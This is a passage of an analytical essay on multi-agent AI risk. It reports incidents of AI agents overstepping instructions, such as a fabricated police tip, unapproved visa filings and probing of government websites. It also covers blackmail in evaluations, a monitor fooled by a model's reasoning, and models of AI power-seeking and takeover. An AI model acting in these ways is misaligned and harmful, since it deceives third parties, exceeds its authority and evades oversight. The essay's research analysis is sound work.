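That search did not settle whether milder cases existed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude running commands on outside servers, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. Some of these cases involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

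The false tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The instructions forbade entering personal data and several other kinds of action, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

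According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told the police on 7 or 8 October, more than a week later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

A delay in noticing matters most when agents can repeat the action. If they take it r times a day and nobody notices for D days, about r × D further cases happen. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported one visa application in May and 19 in August, so whatever happened after the first did not prevent the rest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reported that the White House responded to the incidents by demanding incident reports and corrective action.

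Much can remain uncertain even after disclosure, as OpenAI's case shows. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that the company's agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to SEC systems. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, described the access as unauthorised and dated it to the summer. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, separately found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. It also found activity on other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute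 some of that activity to OpenAI.

Conspicuous attacks seem to come to light faster than quiet actions. In July OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI handled this as a conventional security incident and that it became public the next day. A quiet action that breaks nothing may have no victim to notice it, so someone has to search the records to find it.

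These cases show that AI agents take rare, unapproved actions when companies run them in large numbers, and that companies can take months to find out. But none of the incidents was catastrophic, and most of the known damage was limited or reversible. The cases are better evidence of how often agents overstep their instructions than of how often they take drastic steps.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

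METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against a user's intentions. By mid-2026 the list contained 44 cases. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None disabled monitoring effectively or erased the evidence.

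The list reflects what METR could see and chose to include. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Of the 24 it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic may have the larger share only because it published more detail, or because METR's search found more of its documents. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

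Public reporting has become more regular. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process in September 2026, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. But the company acknowledged that the industry had no common standard for such reports. Because each developer decides what is worth reporting, report counts cannot be used to compare how dangerous their agents are, even if the developers ran the same number of tasks.

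### How rates vary with model, prompt and tools

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports drastic actions in 9 of 43 test runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% range is roughly 11% to 35%. At a rate of 21%, the chance of at least one drastic action in ten independent runs is about 90%. But Mythos 5, the model tested, had been told to carry out a simulated cyberattack, with live internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would take drastic steps in a task such as booking travel.

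The choice of denominator can change a rate enormously. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or one in every 69 million of the 481 million transcripts it searched. The narrower search found six of the seven, at a rate of about one in 24,000. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. All three figures describe closely related behaviour, but the first is so low mainly because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system.

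In the same simulation, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still unacceptable for drastic steps. They took these actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on a real system.

Other tests show similar differences between models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, compares how often models took destructive actions in coding work after testers had written the beginning of their output. The rate was 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Such an opening can push a model towards an action it would seldom begin on its own, so these rates are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often they would act destructively in ordinary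 work.

The same notes report that, in less artificial use, monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs), or fewer than 100 per million. An agent may produce many completions during one task. If a task takes 100 completions, each with an independent 0.01% risk, the risk per task is about 1%. An assessor therefore has to check what a published percentage is a percentage of before using it as p.

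A good result on one test may not carry over to another. The Jerusalem Post described evaluations from 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, typically when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that evaluation. Yet Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the police. The evaluation did not test for made-up statements on web forms, so a perfect score was no evidence about whether a model would make them.

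Changing the prompt can also help show why an agent acts. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with different evidence in the prompt. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, as would be expected if it had made an honest mistake. Mythos 5 behaved more like a reckless agent. Stronger signs that the system was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Models' own explanations are weaker evidence of why they acted. Anthropic at first concluded from them that its models believed they were in a simulation, but later said that this claim was too strong.

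An agent's tools affect how often it takes drastic steps because they determine what it can do. A model without internet access can write a false statement about a murder but can't send it to the police. Giving a model control of a computer may also change how it behaves. NDTV reported that Opus 4.6 was at times too eager when it wrote code or operated a graphical interface, and took risky actions without asking permission.

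### Choosing a value of p for one population

It helps to split p into two parts:

p = (chance that a task offers the opportunity) × (chance that the agent then takes the step).

Suppose one task in 100,000 gives an agent both the means and an apparent reason to attack an outside system, and the agent does so 30% of the time. Then p is three in a million. For an older model that does so 80% of the time, p is eight in a million, about 2.7 times as high. Giving agents internet access on ten times as many tasks could raise p tenfold with no change to the model, which is a larger increase than the difference between the two models.

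Simulations measure fairly well how often an agent takes a drastic step when it has the opportunity, because testers can create the opportunity as often as they like. How often the opportunity arises in real use depends on what customers ask for and how engineers configure the system, and configuration errors are hard to foresee. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Extrapolating from the worst queries in a test, as Jones and colleagues do, would not have covered that situation either, because the test contained nothing like it. A small trial with real users can reveal some of these gaps, but it will miss situations that arise in only one task in 100,000.

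The observed rate must also be corrected for events that monitors miss. If monitors catch a share c of the events, the true rate is the observed rate divided by c. Testers can estimate c by planting known examples among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitors find. The estimate is reliable only if the planted examples are as hard to spot as real ones. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

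The observed count of catastrophic steps is still zero, so assessors can only put an upper bound on the rate, and that bound depends on which runs they include. None of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts revealed a catastrophe. Taken at face value, that gives an upper bound of about six per billion tasks, but few of those tasks would have let an agent cause a catastrophe. The 43 AISI runs come much closer to the dangerous conditions, and none ended in catastrophe either, but with so few runs the upper bound is 7%.

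## How a reckless agent changes what careful agents do

The calculations so far hold each agent's behaviour fixed, so a reckless agent adds only the risk of its own acts. But careful agents respond to what others do. A reckless agent can impose its preferences on them, make their care pointless, give them a reason to strike first, or outcompete them. Any of these effects can turn one reckless agent into several, and each stops under different conditions.

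### The agent that wants the most

The unilateralist's curse involves agents who want the same thing but disagree about the facts, but a related problem arises when agents agree on the facts and want different things. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) examines this problem for solar geoengineering. Methods such as releasing sulfate aerosols are so cheap that a single state could use them alone if it believed itself in peril. Countries prefer different temperatures, and the one that wants the most cooling can keep adding particles until it is satisfied, which sets the climate for everyone. Weitzman called such a country a "free driver", in contrast to a free rider, who leaves others to pay for a shared good.

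Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the idea with 144 students in Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, and each team stood for a country, although the instructions never mentioned climate. In the main part, groups of six teams played 15 rounds. In each round a team received 150 tokens and could buy up to 15 units of "production". If g is the team's own production, G is the group's total and G* is the total that the team would like best, the team earned

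150 − 4g − 10 × |G − G*|.

Two teams had a preferred total (G*) of 2, two had 6 and two had 10, and everyone knew this. The group earns most at a total of 6, with 716 tokens. But a team that prefers 10 gains 10 tokens from each further unit and pays 4 for it, so it has reason to continue until the total reaches 10. The group then earns 620 tokens, or 87% of the maximum. Better information would not prevent this loss, because no team has misjudged anything.

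The students behaved much as one would expect from the arithmetic. Total production averaged 9.8, and the groups earned 82% of the maximum. The teams that wanted the most supplied 86% of the production and earned 65% more than the teams that wanted the least.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, with 192 students in Wyoming and five versions of the game. Each group had three individual players, who could not talk and met new partners every round. In the basic version the total averaged 10.01, and the optimum was again 6. The player who wanted the most supplied only 64% of the total, because the other two also bought some production, against their own interest. A group can therefore overshoot even if its most extreme member does less than theory predicts. In another version, which used the best-shot rule, only the largest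 single contribution counted. The outcome was slightly lower, at 9.48, but the players bought 15.5 units in all, so about six were wasted.

Letting the other agents undo the excess made matters worse. In a second version of the Bologna game, teams could also buy negative production. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the optimum, yet the groups earned only 34% of the maximum. The total was zero or less in about 23% of cases and 15 or more in about 16%. The groups lost twice as many tokens to these swings as teams spent cancelling one another's production. Even the teams that wanted the least, which had the most to gain from undoing, earned 33 tokens a round on average instead of 70. The swings shrank as teams gained experience but never disappeared. If AI agents can reverse one another's changes to a shared system, an assessor should therefore check how widely the system's state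 varies as well as its average.

Free-driving stops when the agents that want the most cannot supply the excess themselves. If each Bologna team could buy only two units, the teams that want 10 would supply four, the teams that want 6 would add two, and the total would stay at the optimum of 6. The cap works because it limits how much the agents that want the most can supply together. Dividing the same capacity among more agents with the same wants would not change the total.

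A large enough charge on excess also stops free-driving. In the Bologna game, a charge of more than 6 tokens on each unit beyond the sixth would remove the incentive. Paying the free driver to hold back is less reliable. In *Governing climate geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) found that side payments, which should work in theory, had only a modest effect in the laboratory, especially in larger groups. Payments made within a structured framework worked better than loose deals between pairs. In the working paper that preceded the 2015 article, Weitzman (2012) showed that a supermajority vote can reach the social optimum in the model. However, a vote helps only if the free driver obeys the result.

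### Care that one member can waste

A careless agent can also make other agents' care much less useful. If several agents release code into one shared system and one doesn't check its code, thorough checks by most of the others achieve little. Checking still takes effort, so the careful agents have less reason to keep doing it.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied this incentive in what economists call a minimum-effort game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

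0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds of a game in which each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1. When students played in fixed pairs instead, 12 of 14 pairs reached the highest effort.

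In the large groups, the students' doubt that everyone else would choose a high effort was enough to set off the decline, even without a reckless member. To see why group size matters so much, suppose that players choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 then earns more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be more than 95% likely to do so, and in a group of 100 the figure is 99.3%. If one member is known to be careless, there is no chance that all the others will choose 7, so choosing 7 is certain to earn less than choosing 1.

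Language models behave differently. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of those units with a preset probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

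This game follows a total-effort rule with a threshold, so players who contribute more can make up for one who contributes less. But when every player contributes exactly an equal share, there is no surplus, and one missing contribution makes the whole group fail, as in a weakest-link game. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when one player was replaced by Qwen3-235B, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues calculated that replacing Qwen3-235B's last-round zeros with ordinary contributions would have let the group reach the target in 92% of the failed mixed games that included it.

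Most of the models did not slide as the human groups did. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and several did so whether or not it made sense. The researchers also placed each model with five partners scripted to follow a fixed rule, and calculated the most profitable response. The models matched that response perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these it happened to be the equal share.

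The models adapted to their partners, but crudely. In games where the partners paid fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid. When the partners never paid and the target was out of reach, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying once failure was certain, but Qwen3-235B paid more than usual, including about 12 units after the game was lost. When GPT-5.6 Luna played with five generous Grok 4.20 players, it cut its total to 10.5 units, about half an equal share.

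A habit of always paying a fair share can therefore keep careful agents from giving up, but it also prevents them from covering for a partner who will fail to pay. Different instructions may weaken the habit. After researchers added to a neutrally worded prompt that only the player's own payoff mattered, Qwen3-235B's average payment fell from 18.7 to 8.2 units and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 19.4 to 13.9. The models also had less chance to learn distrust than the people in the human experiment, because each game started afresh and the decisive failure often came in the last round.

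Small groups with stable membership resist the decline in effort, as the fixed pairs did. Lowering the cost of effort also helps, since a player loses nothing by choosing the maximum of 7 when effort is free. When the outcome depends on total effort, a safety margin can make up for one careless member. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 paid about five units more than the target on average, which was enough to cover for a Qwen3-235B player that skipped its last payment. Under a strict weakest-link rule, extra effort by the others does not raise the minimum, so the group must make its weakest member more careful or exclude it.

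### Moving first out of caution

A careful agent may take a drastic step because it expects a less careful rival to do so if it doesn't. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) models two actors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy wins the whole prize if its system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is unsafe.

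Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each side. An actor thinks that its own system would be safe with probability s₁ and its rival's with probability s₂. Its expected payoffs are then:

- s₁V − (1 − s₁)D − I if it deploys first;
- −(1 − s₂)D if its rival deploys first.

The advantage of going first is the difference between them:

s₁V − I + (s₁ − s₂)D.

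If the actor considers both systems equally safe, the last term is zero. The size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision, because the actor faces the same risk whoever deploys. If it trusts its own system more, the last term is positive and grows with D. The actor deploys once the prize exceeds

V = [I − (s₁ − s₂)D] / s₁.

In this example, I is 10 and the actor estimates its own chance of safety at 80%. The table shows how valuable the prize must be for the actor to deploy, and how valuable it would have to be to justify the actor's own expected losses.

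| Cost of catastrophe | Deploys at, if it thinks its rival equally safe | Deploys at, if it puts its rival at 70% | Prize that would justify the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, an actor that trusts itself slightly more than it trusts its rival would deploy for no prize, just to keep the rival from going first. The actors most worried about catastrophe can thus be the quickest to risk one. Both sides may also believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right. Tan presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the pressure to deploy here comes from rivalry and each side's confidence in itself, whereas the curse can arise from honest, unbiased errors alone.

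The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the actor waits. Suppose instead that the rival would do so only with probability q, and that otherwise nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. Waiting then costs the actor q(1 − s₂)D on average, and the advantage of going first becomes

s₁V − I − [(1 − s₁) − q(1 − s₂)]D.

With safety estimates of 80% and 70%, the expression in square brackets is 0.2 − 0.3q. It is positive when q is below two-thirds, so a worse catastrophe makes the actor more reluctant to deploy, but when q is above two-thirds, a worse catastrophe makes the actor more eager. A reckless rival can therefore change a careful actor's decision by making it nearly certain that somebody will deploy. Several moderately careful rivals can have the same effect. If each would independently deploy with a probability of 10%, eleven of them bring q to 69%.

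Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence fits this reading. If neither side attacks, both survive, so waiting is safe, and the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model choose whether to race at all, while in Tan's model the race has already begun.

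Tan proposes changes to the payoffs that would stop the rush:

- Liability. An actor would post money in advance and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem entirely, the sum would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes is impossible for global ruin. A smaller sum still makes the actor wait for a larger prize.
- Sharing the prize. If the loser receives half, nobody gains by being first. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a share of 40% is enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two sides together.
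- Verification. Reliable proof that a rival is far from ready removes the reason to hurry. But proof that the rival is close can set off a last sprint, so Tan would combine verification with a shared prize.

An actor that trusts its rival's system more than its own also has less reason to rush, because the last term in the original formula becomes negative. Reliable safety comparisons could therefore slow the actor with the less safe system, but they would give its rival a stronger argument for going first.

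In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd extends the race to many actors. Herd assumes that AGI systems reliably obey their owners and that more and more people acquire systems that can improve themselves. Any owner can then order a system to hide, build automated factories, and increase its intelligence until it finds an attack that will work. The first to try probably wins, so every owner has reason to fear the others, and the danger grows with the number of owners. Herd notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far, but it has only nine participants.

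A commenter replied that this argument is self-defeating. If striking first wins, a careful actor could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building dangerous systems, which Herd calls a "pivotal act". If nobody can prevent new systems from appearing, neither can an attacker, so its victory would not last.

The reply is right that a first strike cannot be decisive if a pivotal act is impossible. Herd accepted this and concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread. But Herd added that such an act could be bloody, and that scrupulous people are slower than ruthless ones to risk mass destruction. The worst actor may therefore have the advantage. Even if a careful actor carried out the pivotal act, this drastic step would rest on one group's fallible judgment, so the danger of unilateral action would remain.

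Herd's argument no longer holds if an attack can't succeed in secret or if defenders can survive it, which depends on how much damage one agent can do. It also weakens if there are few owners, they have similar values, and they act together before more people acquire such systems. Herd considers surveillance by a coalition of AGI systems as another solution, though it might reduce privacy.

One attack could also set off others. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) offers the unproved conjecture that one power-seeking AGI system could destabilise the rest, and its model of a single system suggests how the conflict might spread. The system earns one unit of reward per step, values each future step 1% less than the one before, and faces some chance of shutdown by humans at every step. Seizing power removes that chance. If the chance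 of shutdown is 1% per step, the system gains by seizing power as long as it loses less than about 49 units in doing so. If the chance is 10%, the limit rises to about 90. One system's attack could therefore make others more dangerous if it led people to shut them down more readily. But the model assumes that every attempt to seize power succeeds, so it overstates the appeal of conflict if attempts can fail. A system whose goals make seizing power a heavy loss would remain peaceful however likely shutdown became.

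### When the careless earn more

Recklessness can also spread without any agent changing its behaviour, if reckless agents earn more and their owners therefore keep and copy them. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates this with a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with full holds. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. Norms, reputation and law give people some reason for restraint. They argue that AI agents have no equivalent yet, so well-aligned agents may lose to those that ignore warnings.

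This process is faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose each type of boat multiplies in proportion to its earnings, starting from ten careless boats and ninety careful ones. If careless boats earn 20% more per season, they make up half the fleet after about 12 seasons. If they earn only 2% more, because warnings are rare, this takes about 111 seasons. A population of AI agents could change much faster than a fishing fleet because agents can be copied quickly.

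Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection using the payoffs from their games. In any one game, the player who pays least keeps the most, whether or not the group reaches its target, unless a catastrophe is certain to destroy everyone's savings. In a population of only six agents, all playing the same game, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to pay less than its partners. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

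The result changed in larger populations. With 30 agents mixed at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its equal share, at moderate and high risk. This change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. In a larger population, a model that makes its own groups fail can fall behind models in groups that succeed. At low risk, failure did too little harm to have this effect, and Qwen3-235B won at both population sizes. Huynh and colleagues found that the winners could change if selection was weak or if one of the models was missing. The simulation therefore shows that group structure can matter, but it can't be used to predict which type of agent will win in a real market.

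The fishing example lacks the correction that appeared in the larger populations. Careless boats harm the whales but lose nothing themselves, so the harm never puts them at a disadvantage against other boats. A careless agent also keeps its lead when a drastic step harms every agent equally. Selection works against recklessness only if reckless agents, or the groups they belong to, lose more from it than their competitors do.

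A penalty can create that difference. If inspectors catch one careless boat in five, the fine must exceed five times the extra profit from ignoring a warning. Customers can have a similar effect by avoiding agents with a record of harm, if they can tell which agent caused it. Both remedies need several rounds to work, because a careless agent must first cause some harm and then lose by it. If a single catastrophe would end the game, any penalty has to apply to the risk an agent takes, before the harm occurs.

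## Judging how much damage one agent can do

A reckless agent does limited harm if others can stop it early. An agent's reach, the most damage it can do before it is stopped, therefore matters as much as the chance that some agent acts. Defenders of fragmentation expect it to lower reach. Their argument is good for agents that want influence, which takes resources to build up, but weaker for agents willing to destroy things, because destruction can take few resources.

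### Why many agents might limit the damage

The best-known argument is strategy-stealing. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99% of the world's resources, and a hostile AI system controls 1%. We can divide the majority into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the hostile system. If the hostile system gains influence by investing money, building factories or winning allies, each group can do the same. All hundred parties are in identical positions, so each can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, which leaves the majority with 99%. The majority could do better still if its groups joined forces against the hostile system.

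This conclusion depends entirely on symmetry between the parties. The majority's AI systems must be as capable as the hostile one and must do what their owners want. The groups must be able to learn the hostile system's methods and willing to use them. They must also be competing for something of general use, such as money or computing power, that they can gather now and use later. Finally, no party can have the power to eliminate the others, because a hostile system that can destroy the other 99 groups ends up with everything, whatever its starting share.

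In a draft on the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer if several superintelligences shaped the future than if only one did. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

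The thought experiment gives each system an independent 10% chance of sharing human values. The chance that at least one does is 65% with ten systems and over 99% with fifty. But if every developer uses the same training methods, the systems may all turn out well or all turn out badly, and the chance stays near 10%. Any systems that do share human values must also be able to protect people from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could be a casualty of long wars between the systems, and that with enough conflict a single system might be the better choice. They call their preference for several systems tentative.

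Many agents can also police a few. If twenty agents each have an independent 10% chance of noticing that another agent is preparing an attack, the chance that at least one notices is 88%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps the defenders, because only one of them has to notice. Twenty copies of one model would do worse, because they tend to miss the same things. The agent that notices must also have the authority and the time to intervene.

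Rivals can also restrain a leading agent by forming a coalition. A leader that could defeat any one of them may still lose to several together, so rivals who see its lead growing have good reason to combine, but they can do so only if the leader pulls ahead slowly enough for them to respond. Having many systems also lets developers learn from a flawed one and build the next one better, provided the flawed one hasn't already done irreparable damage. Because this benefit depends on a single system's reach being limited, it isn't evidence that its reach is limited.

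Defences may improve along with attacks. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This assumes that the defenders start early and people let them do the work.

*what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* claims more generally that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that such a peace needs a balance of power. Like nuclear deterrence, the peace fails once one side finds a reliable way to win. Equal shares of resources don't guarantee that balance.

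### What a majority cannot copy

Strategy-stealing fails wherever a minority has a method that the majority can't or won't use.

| Minority's advantage | Example | Why the majority can't copy it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Demanding half of everything and threatening to destroy the rest | It values what it would have to destroy | Greater reach |
| Human fragility | Releasing a disease or ruining ecosystems | Machines may need neither health nor ecosystems | Greater reach |
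| Indifference to risk | Using a method that might ruin everyone | It wants to survive | Greater reach |
| Lack of scruples | Lying, stealing or breaking agreements | It accepts moral and legal limits | More influence, sometimes greater reach |
| Single-mindedness | Putting every resource into gaining power | People also want to spend on their lives | More influence |
| Simple aims | Winning people over to a simple ideology | Subtler values may be harder to spread | More influence |
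| Unity | Acting as one coalition | Its members disagree | More influence |

These advantages differ greatly in size. If the minority uses all its resources to gain influence and the majority uses a tenth of its own, the minority's share rises from 1% to about 9%. A credible threat to destroy the world might get the minority half. The majority could refuse, but it would then be relying on the threat being a bluff or on its ability to prevent the attack.

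Proponents of the strategy-stealing argument generally accept that such exceptions exist. They use the argument as a starting point, because each exception gives defenders something to fix. Some critics think the exceptions are so common that the starting point is misleading. The dispute has little bearing on reach, because the argument is about who ends up with influence, and an agent can do immense damage without keeping any influence.

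In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the long-run version of the problem. He distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from wasteful competition such as an arms race, where both sides would prefer fewer weapons, so an agreement can help both. An agent with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No agreement can prevent this, because the agent sees nothing wrong with the waste.

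Such an advantage takes time to build up. A minority with 1% of all resources would need about 460 years to catch up with the majority if it grew 1% a year faster, and about 48 years if it grew 10% a year faster. In the meantime the majority could forbid such agents or cap their growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control, but fears that it could become totalitarian or end learning and experiment. The danger may also be smaller than it looks. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, which would let other agents keep what they have.

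### When attack is faster than defence

An agent that sets out to destroy its rivals leaves them much less time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between a leading system and a follower. The leader needs a time AT to plan and carry out an attack. The follower appears after a lag LT and then needs a time DT to put a defence in place. The leader wins if

AT < LT + DT.

In one of their examples, an attack takes about 30 days, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3 days. The defence is ready on about day 18, and the chance that the attack comes first is 0.3%. In another, an attack takes about 6 days and the lag is 60 days, so the leader is almost certain to win. In a further illustration, for someone who is fairly confident that the lag would last months while attack and defence would take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. Under those conditions, a population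 of many powerful systems would not last, and neither would any safety it offered.

The same inequality applies to a reckless latecomer. If the defenders appear first, the lag is negative, and they can prepare before the attacker exists. A majority of well-behaved systems would often have this head start, but it helps only if they know what to prepare for and can finish most of the work in advance.

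Biology is the usual example of a field where defenders may not be able to keep up with an attacker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the slow part of making a vaccine may be clinical trials and factory production rather than design. The attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. Making the defenders more intelligent does little to speed up trials or production, because these depend on patients and factories.

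*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. When a technology nears the limit of its performance, defenders can no longer rely on having better systems, so the outcome depends on whether the technology itself favours attack. The evidence about biology is still thin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it, and lists many open questions about how to shift the balance towards safety.

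Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that powerful, well-behaved systems could protect the world in many scenarios. Besides the attacker's advantage, Byrnes points to limited resources and people's reluctance to trust such systems enough to let them act. The remaining options are extreme, and Byrnes considers them all unlikely: using force to stop anyone from building AGI, letting friendly systems act without accepting human correction, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI causes a catastrophe. Some of this pessimism rests on assumptions about political choices, though, and governments could decide to give defenders more authority before a disaster.

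Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis (2019) extends the worry to technology in general. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts and at governing itself. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists worked out the details.

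Nobody has shown that a technology this cheap and destructive is possible, but the absence of one so far is weak evidence that none will appear. Similarly, seventy years without harm from rabbits was weak evidence that the next release would be harmless.

### When one weak domain is enough

Excellent computer security does not protect against a disease. More generally, according to an argument from July 2025, if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defences in every other domain make no difference. Defence as a whole would then follow a weakest-link rule, failing if any one domain fails. If six such domains are each independently 95% secure, the chance that all six hold is 74%. With ten domains, it is 60%.

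The claim is true almost by definition, because it covers only domains where winning is enough for a takeover. The disagreement is about which domains those are. An attack within one domain usually has several steps, and it fails if defenders stop any one of them, so the weakest-link rule works against the attacker. An attack with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works only 33% of the time. Several imperfect layers of defence are therefore useful, provided every route open to the attacker passes through them.

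Another part of the same argument is that a rogue system can ignore laws that bind defenders. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but may have no right to disable the attacker's. Police usually have to wait for a crime and have no powers abroad, and an army that acts in another country may start a war. A rogue system can steal money, take over servers and blackmail people. If it gains power without breaking any law, the police have no grounds for stopping it.

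Legal status also has advantages, such as secure funding, public trust and cooperation from the authorities. Which side gains more depends largely on the speed of the attack. A court order that takes three days may be quick enough to stop a slow build-up of power, but not an attack that finishes within a day.

### How the balance changes with scale

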